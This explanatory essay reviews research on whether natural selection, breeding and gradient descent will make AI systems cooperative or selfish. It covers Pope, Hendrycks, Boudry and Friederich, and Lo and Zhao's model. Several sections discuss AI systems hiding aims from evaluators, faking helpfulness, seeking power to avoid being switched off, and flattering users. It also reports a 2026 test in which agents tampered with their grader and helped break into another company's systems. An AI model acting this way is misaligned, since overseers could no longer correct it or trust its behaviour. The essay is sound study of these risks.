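Byrnes thinks today's language models are basically fine, mostly because they imitate human writing. He doesn't expect this to last. He thinks reinforcement learning will probably shape models more and more, and that competition will favour agents that are determined and willing to bend rules. He also expects a later kind of AI that doesn't learn by imitating people at all, and so would have no human attitudes to start from.

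## The case that designers can do better than evolution did

AI developers can, at least to some extent, plan a system's values, inspect what it is learning, and intervene when it learns the wrong thing. Nobody did any of this while human kindness evolved. Some researchers therefore regard many of the differences between evolution and AI training as good news.

### One layer of learning instead of two

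Pope compares AI training to childhood because both act directly on a mind. Gradient descent adjusts the weights that produce an AI's behaviour, much as experience changes the brain. Natural selection could change only the genes that build a brain, so it could not directly change an adult's opinion of her neighbour.

People's lives also provide more evidence than evolution does. Humans evolved only once, under conditions researchers have to guess at, but billions of people have grown up in different circumstances, and anyone can study children today. When Pope first made the argument, he gave human learning about 60% of the weight in his predictions and evolution about 4%. The rest went to sources such as economics and machine-learning experiments, and he later gave much more weight to the experiments.

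Pope finds this evidence fairly reassuring. Someone who grew up loving dogs probably doesn't want a future without dogs, and Pope doubts that great power would change this. An AI might likewise keep the values it formed in training. Whether that is good depends on the training, since someone who grew up enjoying dogfights might also want a future with dogs, but for fighting.

If Pope is right, the example of contraception is weaker evidence about AI than Yudkowsky and Soares think. Ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so none of them could come to value it, and selection can't favour a trait that nobody has. A language model has read a great deal about fairness and promises, so training can at least use those concepts. Pope also argues that because modern people learned from modern rewards, ancestral and modern humans are more like two AIs trained on different data than like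 one AI whose values failed in a new environment.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, replied that if values depend so heavily on the details of training, that is little comfort, because developers will change those details with every new model. Pope answered that he couldn't see where else an AI's values would come from. Pope seems right, but this means developers have to get the details right again each time.

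### What animals learned and lost

Soares has warned of a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly spread to many fields while the methods that kept it well behaved stop working. He points to humans, whose abilities grew explosively in a tiny fraction of evolutionary time. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes that growth to a peculiar inefficiency in evolution. What an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies, because only its genes pass to the next generation. Humans escaped this limit when they began to pass on part of their learning through culture.

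Pope estimates that culture would advance roughly 100,000 times faster than genes. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection takes one step. Even if culture keeps only one in 10,000 of those adjustments, about 120,000 survive. The estimate relies on a guess that one adjustment in a brain is worth at least as much as one generation of selection.

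AI developers put most of their computing power into one large model, rather than training millions of tiny models and deleting each one after a short life. So there is no comparable amount of wasted learning that a later change could put to use. Pope compares evolution to a carmaker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers can learn almost nothing from those explosions about the safety of their own cars. He still thinks AI could advance very fast, for instance if AI systems did AI research or improved their own training data. He considers the second riskier, because a model that learns from its predecessors' output might drift away from human values.

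Mowshowitz argues that the example still has some value despite a difference in one mechanism. If the carmaker with the landmines had also built the world's best cars and dominated the market, people would have learned something about how far to trust carmakers. He also argues that if humans had advanced slowly and consciously pursued genetic fitness, people would surely have found that reassuring about AI, so the opposite should worry them.

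Pope replied that an observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Pope thinks the waste in evolution made a sudden human leap almost certain, whether or not learning systems in general tend to make such leaps. The human leap would then be no evidence either way about that tendency. The reasoning is sound, but it requires knowing that this waste caused the leap.

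Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that anyone knows this. Animals do pass on some of what they learn. Their young imitate them, and beavers leave dams behind. In two regions of the monkey brain, about 10% of neurons respond similarly whether a monkey makes a hand movement or watches another make it. If animals were already so well equipped to imitate, it is odd that they didn't gain much more from it. Kulveit suspects that culture did more than let each generation pass more on to the next. He thinks it was also a second kind of evolution, in which ideas spread and changed across many brains at once, and that it led to fire, language and trade. If something similar can happen among AI systems, sudden leaps become more likely.

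One reader answered that imitation and dams carry far less than speech and don't let improvements accumulate across generations. This answer preserves much of Pope's explanation, but it doesn't justify his confidence that the human leap is no evidence about AI. Training methods have also changed since he wrote. A later commenter on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* asked whether models that write out long chains of reasoning bring back the old arrangement, since a model may work something out and then lose it when the reasoning ends. Another reader replied that developers can train on the reasoning as well as its result, and that the model doesn't start again from nothing.

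If human evolution provides almost no evidence about AI, as Pope argues, then it gives no reason to expect an AI to become ruthless, but optimists also can't cite the evolution of human sympathy as evidence that an AI will become kind.

### Whether fitness was ever the target

Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI and psychology, has a different objection to the contraception example. He thinks it is misleading to say that natural selection optimized humans for fitness, because fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not itself what selection favours.

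He illustrates this with a breeder who likes pale moths. Of 100 moths, 36 carry two copies of a gene variant for paleness, 16 carry two copies of a variant for darkness, and 48 carry one of each. The breeder keeps all 36 moths with two pale copies, 36 of the 48 with one of each, and 8 of the 16 with two dark copies. Each moth kept passes on 100 gene copies. The pale variant goes from 120 copies to 5,400, or 45 for each original copy, and the dark variant goes from 80 to 2,600, or 32.5 for each. Those two ratios are the variants' fitness. The breeder wanted pale moths, and fitness only measures how strongly the breeder favoured them.

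In nature, the favoured trait keeps changing. Soot from factories made dark moths harder for birds to spot, and cleaner air later favoured pale ones again. Some bacteria make a poison along with its antidote. Once they have killed all their vulnerable rivals, making the poison wastes energy, so they evolve to stop making it. The antidote is then a waste too, and they lose it as well. Once no bacteria have the antidote, making the poison is an advantage again.

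Sotala thinks people still want most of what selection favoured in their ancestors, including sex, children and many other things that compete with children. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, have always had smaller families than farmers, and some limited their families by infanticide long before modern contraception. In a 2022 study, 22% of the people polled neither had children nor wanted them, so a large majority had children or wanted them. If human desires survived an enormous growth in human abilities, an AI trained steadily towards one target might keep to it even better. Sotala treats this as weak evidence and is wary of arguing from evolution at all.

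One commenter objected that the target also shifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several AI systems learn by playing with or against one another. A program learning the board game Go may win early with a trick that fools weak opponents, but the trick stops earning rewards once those opponents learn to counter it. Sotala replied that the program is still rewarded for winning. The bacteria are more like a Go player who is rewarded for winning one month and for losing the next.

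The commenter's other objection is harder to answer. Even if an AI's desires never change, its behaviour can. An AI might want something of no interest to humans and treat people well only as a means to that end, because they could switch it off. If they lost that power, it would stop treating them well, even though its desires had stayed the same. So developers need to know which desires they have produced, as well as whether those desires will last.

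### Belyaev's foxes

AI development is more like selective breeding than natural selection. Developers choose what a model reads and what earns it a reward, and they decide which models to release and build on. In one respect they have more control than parents, who can't choose what a child's brain finds rewarding. Some children enjoy humiliating others, but developers can try to make sure that a model is never rewarded for cruelty.

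The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev ran the best-known experiment on how far breeding can change behaviour. He started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from fur farms and bred those that showed the least fear when someone put a hand into their cage. Fewer than a fifth of each generation bred. Scientific American's *Man's new best friend?* explains that the staff didn't train the foxes and kept contact with them brief, so that any tameness would come from breeding rather than experience. The breeding continued for more than 40 generations.

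Undark's *The Fox in the Time Machine* (2019) reports that within six generations, foxes that wagged their tails and begged for belly rubs had replaced foxes that fled or attacked. Only 2% of the sixth generation belonged to the friendliest class, the "elite", but the share later reached about 70%. In Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*, Belyaev's collaborator recalls that one elite female charmed a war-hardened general into squatting to stroke her.

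The foxes also seemed to change in ways nobody had selected for. National Geographic's *animal domestication* reports floppier ears and patchy coats after nine generations, and Undark adds curly tails, shorter snouts and lower stress hormone levels. Belyaev thought one collection of genes was responsible for tameness, perhaps in every species people could domesticate. Many scientists came to believe that selecting for tameness alone produces all these changes.

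Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, dispute this. The foxes' ancestors came from fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had bred them since the late 1800s, and they were already unusually friendly. Patchy coats and ears that were slow to stand up had appeared there before Belyaev began. Such traits also remained uncommon among the selected foxes. White patches occurred in 12% of them and curled tails in 9%, compared with 1% of unselected foxes in each case. Ears were slow to stand up in 0.23% of selected foxes and 0.17% of unselected ones. With so few founders, chance alone could have produced these differences.

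Despite this criticism, the evidence that selection changed the foxes' behaviour still holds. Lord and colleagues accept that the selected foxes inherit differences in how they develop socially, but they think the change came quickly because the variation was already there. When Belyaev tried the same with wild river otters, few of them bred in captivity and the project ended. A language model is more like the foxes than the otters, because it has absorbed a good deal of human friendliness from text before anyone selects for it. An AI that had never learned from people might be more like the otters. The history of the foxes weakens the evidence that selecting animals for one trait changes others, but the experiment by Betley and colleagues shows that training a language model for one trait can change others.

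### AI as a domesticated species

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich use domestication to answer Dan Hendrycks's argument that competition will select selfish AI systems. They agree that AI development meets Lewontin's three requirements for natural selection. But dog breeding meets them too, and it has produced many meek and obedient animals. In their view, selfishness tends to come from blind selection, in which whatever is best at surviving and reproducing spreads. Under domestication, people control reproduction, and they seldom breed dogs that attack them.

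By this test, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. AI systems pass it easily, because GPT-5 didn't arise from GPT-4 outcompeting rival models in the wild. In *The Selfish Machine*, a version of the argument for general readers, Boudry (2025) names designers, consumers and regulators among the selectors. He expects nearly all of them to select against selfishness; even an army that wants killer robots doesn't want them to kill their makers.

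Boudry and Friederich don't think fierce competition between companies changes this. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. After the Lockerbie bombing exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, the costs helped to bankrupt the airline. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate, because it has far more uses than an aircraft and engineers understand it less well. They also warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", since people have bred some dogs to be vicious. If AI systems began to copy themselves without human control, they would "go feral", and Hendrycks's fears would be justified.

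Breeding has never completely removed the instincts that evolution gave domestic animals. Boudry notes that dogs still bite and cattle still kick and struggle after thousands of years of domestication. He suggests that AI needn't have this problem, because it has no wild ancestor. But a language model learns from the writing of evolved creatures, and might pick up their fear of death as well as their politeness.

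Heylighen comes to a similar conclusion because people select AI for usefulness, and no model has had to survive on its own. If the electricity failed, a model would do nothing to restore it, because that is the data centre staff's job. He therefore expects AI to be submissive, with no drive to dominate anyone. He worries more that it will be too submissive, and points to chatbots that agreed with paranoid or suicidal users until the users got worse. An AI might also do wrong to help its user, for instance by finding material to blackmail a boss who was about to fire them. Heylighen thinks developers can train models to refuse such obvious wrongs.

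This is a good argument against an inborn lust for power, but an AI could seek power without one, because almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off. Boudry and Friederich leave this second argument outside the scope of their paper. Heylighen rejects it because he thinks a mind flexible enough to cope with the real world can't be ruled by a single goal. But an agent with several goals also has a reason to stay switched on. A chatbot loses little if it is turned off between questions, but an agent turned off halfway through a week's work can't finish it.

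### What breeders can measure

Darwin wrote of breeders that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". Belyaev wanted tame foxes, so he selected those that stayed calm when a hand came into the cage. This worked because a fox that is calm around a hand is usually calm around people. Developers who want a cooperative AI also have to select on something visible, such as users' ratings or test scores, but these may be less reliable signs of the trait they want. Suppose an AI negotiator gets a rating from its partner after every deal. It could earn high ratings by being fair, or by making its partners happy with deals that are bad for them.

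Heylighen discusses this problem as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. Universities that judge scientists by how many papers they publish get more papers, with less in each. Pope describes a similar limit on how far a model can improve itself. The model produces many answers, a grader picks the best, and the model trains on those. In chess this can go on for a very long time, because the rules determine who won. In most other fields, high scores eventually stop indicating good answers. Cooperation is surely one of these fields, since no set of rules determines whether a compromise was fair.

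A clever enough AI could also behave well because it knew that people were selecting for good behaviour. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would already have to be selfish to hide its selfishness, so deception can't explain how selfishness arises in the first place. That is a fair answer to Hendrycks, but it doesn't help developers much. An AI has a reason to hide any aim that developers would want to remove, selfish or not, and their tests would then favour the AIs that hid such aims best. Belyaev didn't have this problem with his foxes because they didn't know they were being tested, whereas a language model may well have read about the test.

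## The case that competition will select selfish AI systems

Boudry and Friederich compare AI with domestic animals to answer Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. In 2023 Hendrycks published the first full statement of the view that natural selection will act on AI systems whatever their designers intend. On this view, one careful company achieves little by building a kind AI, because other companies will build less kind ones that win more business and are copied more often.

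Hendrycks argues that AI easily meets Lewontin's three requirements for natural selection. AI systems vary, because armies, banks and lonely teenagers want different things from them. They pass on traits, because developers reuse weights and data, and even models trained from scratch reuse much of the design of earlier ones. Some spread more than others, because people copy the systems that work best and stop running the rest.

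Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner. The behaviour spreads even though the lions don't understand why. Similarly, an AI that runs half of a company's daily operations is harder to switch off than one that only drafts letters, so it is more likely to be running in five years, even if it has no desire to survive. Heylighen's point that language models have no drive to preserve themselves is therefore not a full answer to Hendrycks.

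Suppose one firm tells its AI never to break the law, and a rival tells its AI never to get caught breaking the law. The rival's AI can do everything the first one can, and it can also break the law when that is profitable. If nobody notices, the rival grows and other firms copy its AI. The example works only if hidden misconduct is profitable on average, including the times when it is discovered.

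Hendrycks also expects competition to change what AI systems care about. He argues that if AIs could edit their own values, those that came to value only their own spread would displace the rest. Some human kindness may exist because people's feelings don't always serve their evolutionary fitness, and AIs shaped by such intense competition would have no such mismatch. This is the most speculative part of his argument. It also conflicts with Christiano's point that competition would barely weaken a preference that takes almost no resources to act on.

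### Why kinship, reciprocity and group selection would not protect humans

Natural selection has produced plenty of cooperation, and Hendrycks asks whether the mechanisms behind it would also lead AI systems to treat humans well. Hamilton's rule for helping relatives gives humans little reason to expect help from AIs. Humans are more closely related to cows than to any AI, and that kinship has done little to protect cows from humans. Two copies of the same model are at least as alike as identical twins, so kin selection would tend to make AIs favour one another.

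Reciprocity requires each side to have something the other wants, which is why people trade favours with other people but rarely with ravens. Hendrycks thinks AI systems would find humans useful for a while but would later gain more from dealing with one another. A good reputation among humans would then matter little. But other AIs might care how an AI treats humans, much as people avoid doing business with a man who kicks his dog. This possibility makes Hendrycks's conclusion less secure for reciprocity than for kinship.

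Group selection would work against humans once a team of AIs did better without human members. It also tends to produce kindness within groups and cruelty between them. Chimpanzees help members of their own troop and attack other troops without mercy.

Hendrycks also does not count on AI systems to become kind through reasoning. Reason would have to be able to discover moral truths, these truths would have to be good for humans, and an AI that knew them would have to act on them. For example, an AI convinced that only total happiness matters might replace people with digital minds that need less space and energy.

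Much of this argument concerns a time when humans have nothing left to offer. It applies less to the years before then, when people still own the computers and pay for the electricity.

### Cowen's objection

In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* on Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks had offered verbal arguments instead of the kind of model that biologists and economists routinely build. Cowen wanted such a model to reflect that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least early on, and that few people look for ruthless assistants. He also wanted it to include people's ability to tie an AI's rewards to its results, as employers do with staff, and to stop investing in AIs that shirk. Hendrycks put the chance of doom above 80%, and Cowen asked whether he could persuade him to lower that estimate.

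In the draft paper *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) model an economy in which each machine divides its output between goods for people and new machines like itself. If buyers can read a machine's software perfectly, they pay less for machines that make too many new machines, so those machines die out. But if buyers' reading is even slightly imperfect, the only stable outcome is that machines make only more machines and people get nothing.

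This happens because the smallest deviations are the hardest to detect. As a deviation shrinks, the market's penalty for it shrinks much faster than the reproductive advantage it gives, so a slightly greedier machine can always spread. In Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Cowen welcomed the model but suggested changes, such as rising costs that would slow the machines' reproduction and a wider choice of contracts.

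### Helpfulness as insurance

In 1863 Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because their existence would depend on people. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, show that this dependence is not enough for helpfulness to spread. If a helpful AI makes people richer, and richer people run more AIs of every kind, unhelpful AIs gain just as much without giving up anything to help. Helpfulness can spread only if people treat helpful AIs better than unhelpful ones. Lo and Zhao's main result is that this can happen when people decide what to repair after a breakdown.

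Their model divides AI into instances, each using the same fixed amount of computing power. Instances that inherit the same behaviour form a lineage. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which lasts about three months to a year. In each generation, an instance either helps people, which takes up a fraction *c* of the resources it could have used to make copies, or uses all its resources to make copies. Lo and Zhao call the first behaviour aligned and the second self-directed. A lineage inherits its aligned share *f*, the chance that any one of its instances helps.

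Instances of a lineage share weights and infrastructure, so a single fault can bring them all down, which happens with probability *p* in each generation. People then restore some instances and try to pick the ones that helped them. They restore an aligned instance with probability *s*, the accuracy of their targeting, and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*. They therefore restore a share *q* = *fs* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *s*) of the lineage, where *f* is the fraction of instances that are aligned.

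After a failure, every instance leaves *A* copies through the lineage's own efforts, and each one that people restore leaves another *H*. In a normal generation, a self-directed instance leaves *m* copies. The lineage's average growth rate is then:

*p* log(*A* + *qH*) + (1 − *p*) log(*m*(1 − *cf*))

The logarithms are there because growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so a single generation without survivors ends the lineage, however well it did before.

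In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, failures occur in 5% of generations, helping costs 10%, people target perfectly, and the AIs cannot restore themselves (*p* = 0.05, *c* = 0.10, *s* = 1, *A* = 0, with *H* = 1 and *m* = 2). That means one failure every 20 generations on average. For each instance it started with, a lineage would then have this many:

| Aligned share | After 19 normal generations | After one failure |
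|---|---|---|
| 0% | 524,000 | 0 |
| 10% | 433,000 | 43,000 |
| 50% | 198,000 | 99,000 |
| 100% | 71,000 | 71,000 |

The lineage that never helps people grows fastest and then disappears, while the one that always helps is safe but grows slowly. The optimal aligned share is *p*/*c*, which is one half here. Helping people works like insurance, because it slows the lineage's growth in good times but protects it in bad times.

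If people make mistakes, or the AIs can partly restore themselves, the best share is lower:

*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *A*/*H*)/(2*s* − 1)

It is zero if this number is negative. With 90% accuracy, the best share in the example falls from 50% to 38%, because people now rescue some instances that did nothing for them. If the AIs also have a tenth of people's capacity for restoring them, the best share falls to 26%.

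Selection removes helpfulness altogether if people's targeting is less than about 74% accurate, even when the AIs cannot restore themselves. It also does so if the AIs' capacity to restore themselves exceeds about 53% of the human capacity to restore them, even when people target perfectly. These limits tighten to about 86% and 20% if failures occur in only 2% of generations, so making AI more reliable would weaken the incentive to help.

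### How the conditions can erode

A lineage could use resources for its own backups instead of for helping people. In the example, an instance uses a tenth of its resources to help people and gets one copy restored after a failure. Once using that tenth for backups restores more than one copy, selection favors backups and helping disappears.

Growth can have the same effect even if the technology doesn't improve. If a fixed number of human engineers repairs a growing population of AIs, each AI gets less help, and its own modest ability to recover matters more. If the AIs can keep multiplying without human help, helpfulness eventually disappears permanently.

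Accurate targeting is hard to keep up because it can be a public good, which benefits people whether or not they helped provide it. Somebody has to spend time finding out which AIs were really helpful. If this work makes AIs more helpful to everyone, a person who restores AIs at random benefits without doing any of it.

Lo and Zhao treat careful and careless people as two inherited types. In their model, the careless type takes over unless careful people keep enough of the benefit for themselves and are numerous enough at the start to influence how the AIs evolve. Free-riding doesn't depend on the odd assumption that people inherit care in choosing software, since anyone who can rely on other people's checking has a reason not to check. Governments deal with similar problems by paying inspectors out of taxes, an option the model leaves out.

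AI systems might do some of the targeting themselves. In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) simulated farmers run by a language model. They grew hops or barley, traded to make beer, and decided how much beer to give to humans and how much to spend on more farms. Each followed a short written constitution, which it revised after every round. Farmers whose constitution only required them to give humans at least half soon lost out to selfish ones. Farmers who also refused to trade with selfish farmers lasted longer, but they collapsed too. Those that lasted longest enforced sharing only while they were in a large majority.

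The farmers could read one another's constitutions before trading, which made selfishness easy to spot. But their task was harder than that of human groups in another way. People who punished cheats sustained cooperation that strengthened their own group, whereas giving beer to humans left the farmers as a group with less to use for expansion.

### Whether enough alignment would survive

Selection might preserve some helpfulness, but less than people need. If a self-directed instance does half as much harm as an aligned one does good, then once AIs greatly outnumber people, at least a third of what they do must be aligned to avoid net harm to people. With failures in 2% of generations and a cost of 10%, selection favours an aligned share of at most a fifth. If the AIs can also multiply without human help, and faster than people do, the human population in Lo and Zhao's model shrinks to zero.

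In the model, AIs that cannot restore themselves at all never drive people to extinction. As the human population falls, people can repair less, so each failure destroys more of the AIs and the AIs do less harm.

When the AIs can restore themselves, the outcome may depend on luck. Lo and Zhao simulated 1,000 histories that began in the same state. In 52% of them, the human population grew fast enough within ten human generations to make sufficient alignment advantageous. One history that went well had five failures in the first human generation, which slowed the AIs down, while one that went badly had only one failure in that generation.

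To see how demanding their conditions are, Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of parameter values, all with AIs that couldn't restore themselves. Selection favoured enough alignment in 2.4% of them. This figure is not an estimate of humanity's chances, because nobody knows the real parameter values. In particular, we have no record for estimating how often a failure would wipe out every instance that people didn't restore.

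### How a defender of breeding would answer

The model's most important assumption is that inherited behaviour spreads only through reproduction. A lineage never changes its aligned share, so the average changes only when some lineages multiply faster than others. But real developers can retrain a model after one bad week, or copy what works from a competitor. A defender of the breeding view would say that Lo and Zhao have left out most of what developers do, and that people don't need to wait for a disaster before rewarding a helpful AI.

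Lo and Zhao do allow for rewards in normal times, such as data, hardware or money. If *B* is the reward as a fraction of an instance's normal output of copies, selection favours complete alignment whenever (2*s* − 1)*B* is at least *c*. This resembles Hamilton's rule, with targeting accuracy in place of relatedness. At 90% accuracy and a cost of 10%, a reward of 12.5% is enough.

A reward of 20% raised the proportion of random combinations with enough alignment from 2.4% to 36.4%. The version with this reward is probably closer to present conditions than one in which people only make repairs, because paying customers already influence which AIs companies keep running. It also includes the preference for AIs that please people, which Cowen found missing from Hendrycks's paper.

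Hendrycks would reply that the developers acting as breeders are not free to choose. If a company must pick the most competitive AI or go bankrupt, market pressure determines its choice, so he already counts nearly all commercial AI development as natural selection. His argument depends on how much competitive pressure developers face and on whether markets reward selfish systems at all.

Lo and Zhao's assumption that each instance chooses independently also favours alignment, because half of a lineage can then help people while the other half makes copies. If copies of one model all act alike, selection favours helping either always or never. In the first example, with perfect targeting, selection would then favour never helping once the AIs had only about 16% of the human capacity for restoration, instead of 53%.

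The model also covers only what AIs do, not why they do it. An AI might help people because it cares about them or because it expects them to repair it. So even the favourable results are not evidence that selection would make AIs value people for their own sake.

Breeders can refuse to copy AIs that they judge to be selfish, but this may reward AIs for looking helpful. In another of Lo and Zhao's examples, evaluators are wrong 10% of the time, helping carries a 10% penalty, and faking it carries a 15% penalty. If people block 30% of the copies of any AI they judge selfish, real helpfulness is the best strategy. If they block 90%, faking is better, because evaluators sometimes misjudge a real helper, which then loses most of its copies.

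Lo and Zhao point to a 2026 test at OpenAI in which about 1,200 AI agents directed much of their activity at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them helped break into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The case shows that AIs can act against their evaluators, but it doesn't show that selection between lineages caused this behavior.

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, imagines AIs that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each one gets. Variation is no longer blind, and people control reproduction, as breeders do. But if an AI gets more computing power by deceiving evaluators than it would through ability alone, selection favours both ability and deception. Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on well-defined tasks instead of by human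 judgement. This could work for proving theorems, but not for treating people fairly.

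## Whether training by gradient descent works like natural selection

Hendrycks and his critics disagree about selection between AI systems. The hopeful argument also assumes that training a single model strengthens its cooperative dispositions much as natural selection strengthened those of humans. The two processes share some mathematics, but they differ in where new variants come from, how quickly rare traits can spread and what a successor inherits.

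### The Price equation

In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published an equation for the change in a population's average trait from one step to the next:

change in average trait = Cov(*w*, *s*) + E(*w* × Δ*s*)

Here *s* is how much of the trait a member has, and Δ*s* is the difference in the trait between that member and its copies or offspring. The relative fitness *w* is the number of copies the member leaves, divided by the population's average. E is the average over the whole population. The covariance Cov(*w*, *s*) is the average of *w* × *s* minus the product of the averages of *w* and *s*, and it is positive when members with more of the trait leave more copies. The covariance measures selection, and the second term measures change during transmission.

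*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) applies the equation to reinforcement learning by treating a model's possible outputs as the population. An output's *w* is its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Suppose that 20% of a negotiating model's answers offer an equal split. A training step makes each of these answers 1.2 times as likely and every other answer 0.95 times as likely, so the average *w* is 0.2 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 1. If *s* is 1 for an answer that offers an equal split and 0 for any other, the average of *w* × *s* is 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24. The covariance of *w* and *s* is 0.24 − 1 × 0.20 = 0.04, so the share of answers that offer an equal split rises from 20% to 24%. An answer that offers an equal split still offers one after the model has changed, so Δ*s* is zero and selection accounts for the whole rise.

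Children do not always turn out like their parents. Suppose that 20% of parents are generous and have 1.2 times the average number of children, but that one in ten of those children grows up stingy. Ignoring the other parent, and assuming that stingy parents have only stingy children, the next generation would be 24% generous if every child of a generous parent were generous. Imperfect transmission lowers that share by 0.2 × 1.2 × 0.1 = 0.024, to 21.6%.

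### What a shared equation implies

The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives both natural selection and gradient descent from the Price equation. If many copies of a network differ slightly in one weight, their fitness can be plotted against that weight and a best-fitting straight line drawn through the points. Selection changes the average weight by the covariance between fitness and the weight, which equals the slope of this line multiplied by the variance of the weight. The variance measures how widely the copies differ.

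When the copies become so alike that they are effectively one network, the slope of the line becomes the gradient, the rate at which performance changes as the weight changes. A step size replaces the variance. The result is gradient descent, which moves each weight by the gradient times a step size. Steven Frank obtains many other training methods by adding noise or momentum, or by rescaling the steps.

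This result gives little reason to expect the two processes to produce similar minds. Steven Frank himself calls the Price equation "simply notational", because it only rearranges the definition of a change in an average. It holds whether kindness spreads or dies out, and it can't predict which will happen because it doesn't specify how kindness affects fitness.

The derivation also shows that selection needs variance, unlike gradient descent. If everyone in a population is equally kind, selection can't make them kinder, however useful that would be. Gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a number the developer chooses, so it can change a weight even though there is only one model.

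### Blind and directed change

Mutations occur regardless of whether they will help. Most do nothing useful, and the helpful ones spread only because their bearers leave more descendants. Testing a billion weights one at a time would likewise take a billion trials, but computing the gradient for all of them at once takes only a few times as much computation as running the network.

A population that is still adapting by natural selection grows less than one that is already adapted. In a 1961 model by the geneticist Motoo Kimura, the lost growth is proportional to the information the population gains about its environment. In *The efficiency of information gain by natural selection*, McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues (2026) found that this model did not fit selection experiments on the bacterium *E. coli*. They proposed a more general limit, in which a population's information gain cannot exceed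 its "regret". Regret measures how far the population's growth falls short of that of a reference population with a fixed mix of types in the same environments.

McGee and colleagues also show that natural selection is, in the long run, an optimal method for the basic problem that evolving populations face. Selection is therefore not a clumsy version of gradient descent, which a population of birds could not use because it has no way to calculate a gradient.

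Gradient descent changes a model in a particular direction, but it has no foresight. The gradient is calculated only from the model's performance on the current training examples, so it doesn't favour a model that cares about others over one that scores equally well on those examples without caring. The speed of training helps developers who have a good measure of cooperation, but with a poor measure it produces the wrong result sooner.

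### Reinforcement learning as a mixture

Reinforcement learning combines a partly random search with a computed change to the model's weights. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model writes several answers to the same question and a grader scores each one. The answers are sampled at random, though earlier training has made some far more probable than others. Training then computes how to change the weights so that answers scoring above the group's average become more likely and those scoring below it become less likely. If every answer gets the same score, the scores don't change the weights.

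The method therefore depends on the model occasionally doing the right thing already. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studies this dependence in agents that had to abandon a habit after it had failed. When too few groups of attempts contained a success, the agents kept the old habit. Above a threshold, they discovered the switch and applied it across different rules. The paper suggests that developers can help a stalled run pass the threshold by continuing it instead of restarting, or by showing the agent the same problems more than once. The study did not run this training on a model with ordinary pretraining, because the one it tried, OLMo-3-7B, could not yet play whole games reliably.

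*Select and Improve* (2026) distinguishes two effects of reinforcement learning, which can select among strategies a model encountered in pretraining and can make the model better at one of them. Selection sometimes contributes more than improvement to the gains from reinforcement learning, and training can lead the model to use different strategies for different problems. If the same holds for social behaviour, human writing supplies the variants of behaviour and reinforcement learning selects among them.

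The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics to predict which behaviours will spread. Each batch of training raises a behaviour's log-weight, which determines how likely the model is to produce it, by

*κη* × *π* × *Ā*

Here *π* is the share of outputs that show the behaviour, *Ā* is how far those outputs score above the group average (after rescaling), and *κη* is a constant for the training method. The developers compared predictions with results across 318 training runs. They predicted changes in behaviour more accurately when they used both a behaviour's share before reinforcement learning and its advantage under the reward than when they used that share alone.

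The formula implies that rare behaviours spread much more slowly than they would under natural selection. Suppose that bearers of a trait leave 20% more copies than everyone else in each generation. The ratio of bearers to non-bearers then grows by 20% per generation, however rare the trait is. In reinforcement learning, a rare behaviour turns up in few of the sampled answers, so training has few chances to strengthen it. If the gap in scores stays constant, and the step size makes the two processes equally fast once half the population has the trait, they take roughly this long to reach one half:

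| Starting share | Natural selection (generations) | Reinforcement learning (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 | 18 |
| 1% | 25 | 150 |
| 0.1% | 38 | 1,400 |

Dispositions that are already common when reinforcement learning begins have a large advantage over rare ones. This helps developers whose models have picked up decent habits from human text. It also means that a rare disposition to care about partners could easily lose to a common substitute, such as saying whatever sounds polite, even if caring would eventually score a little better.

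Training can also use up the variety it depends on. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) trained models on problems without an answer key, rewarding each answer that agreed with the majority of the model's own answers. The answers quickly became shorter and more alike. They stayed that way under the simpler of two methods, but variety recovered under the other, which also rewarded unusual answers. Natural selection reduces variety too, but mutation keeps adding more without needing a reward.

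### Methods closer to evolution

Some AI training methods resemble natural selection more closely than gradient descent does. An evolution strategy adds random noise to the weights of many copies of a model, tests the copies, and shifts the original's weights towards those of the copies that did well. Researchers used this method to fine-tune language models in 2025. Like mutation, the noise isn't directed towards improvement, but the copies don't start competing lineages. Each round combines them into one model, and with enough copies the resulting change in the weights is close to the one gradient descent would make.

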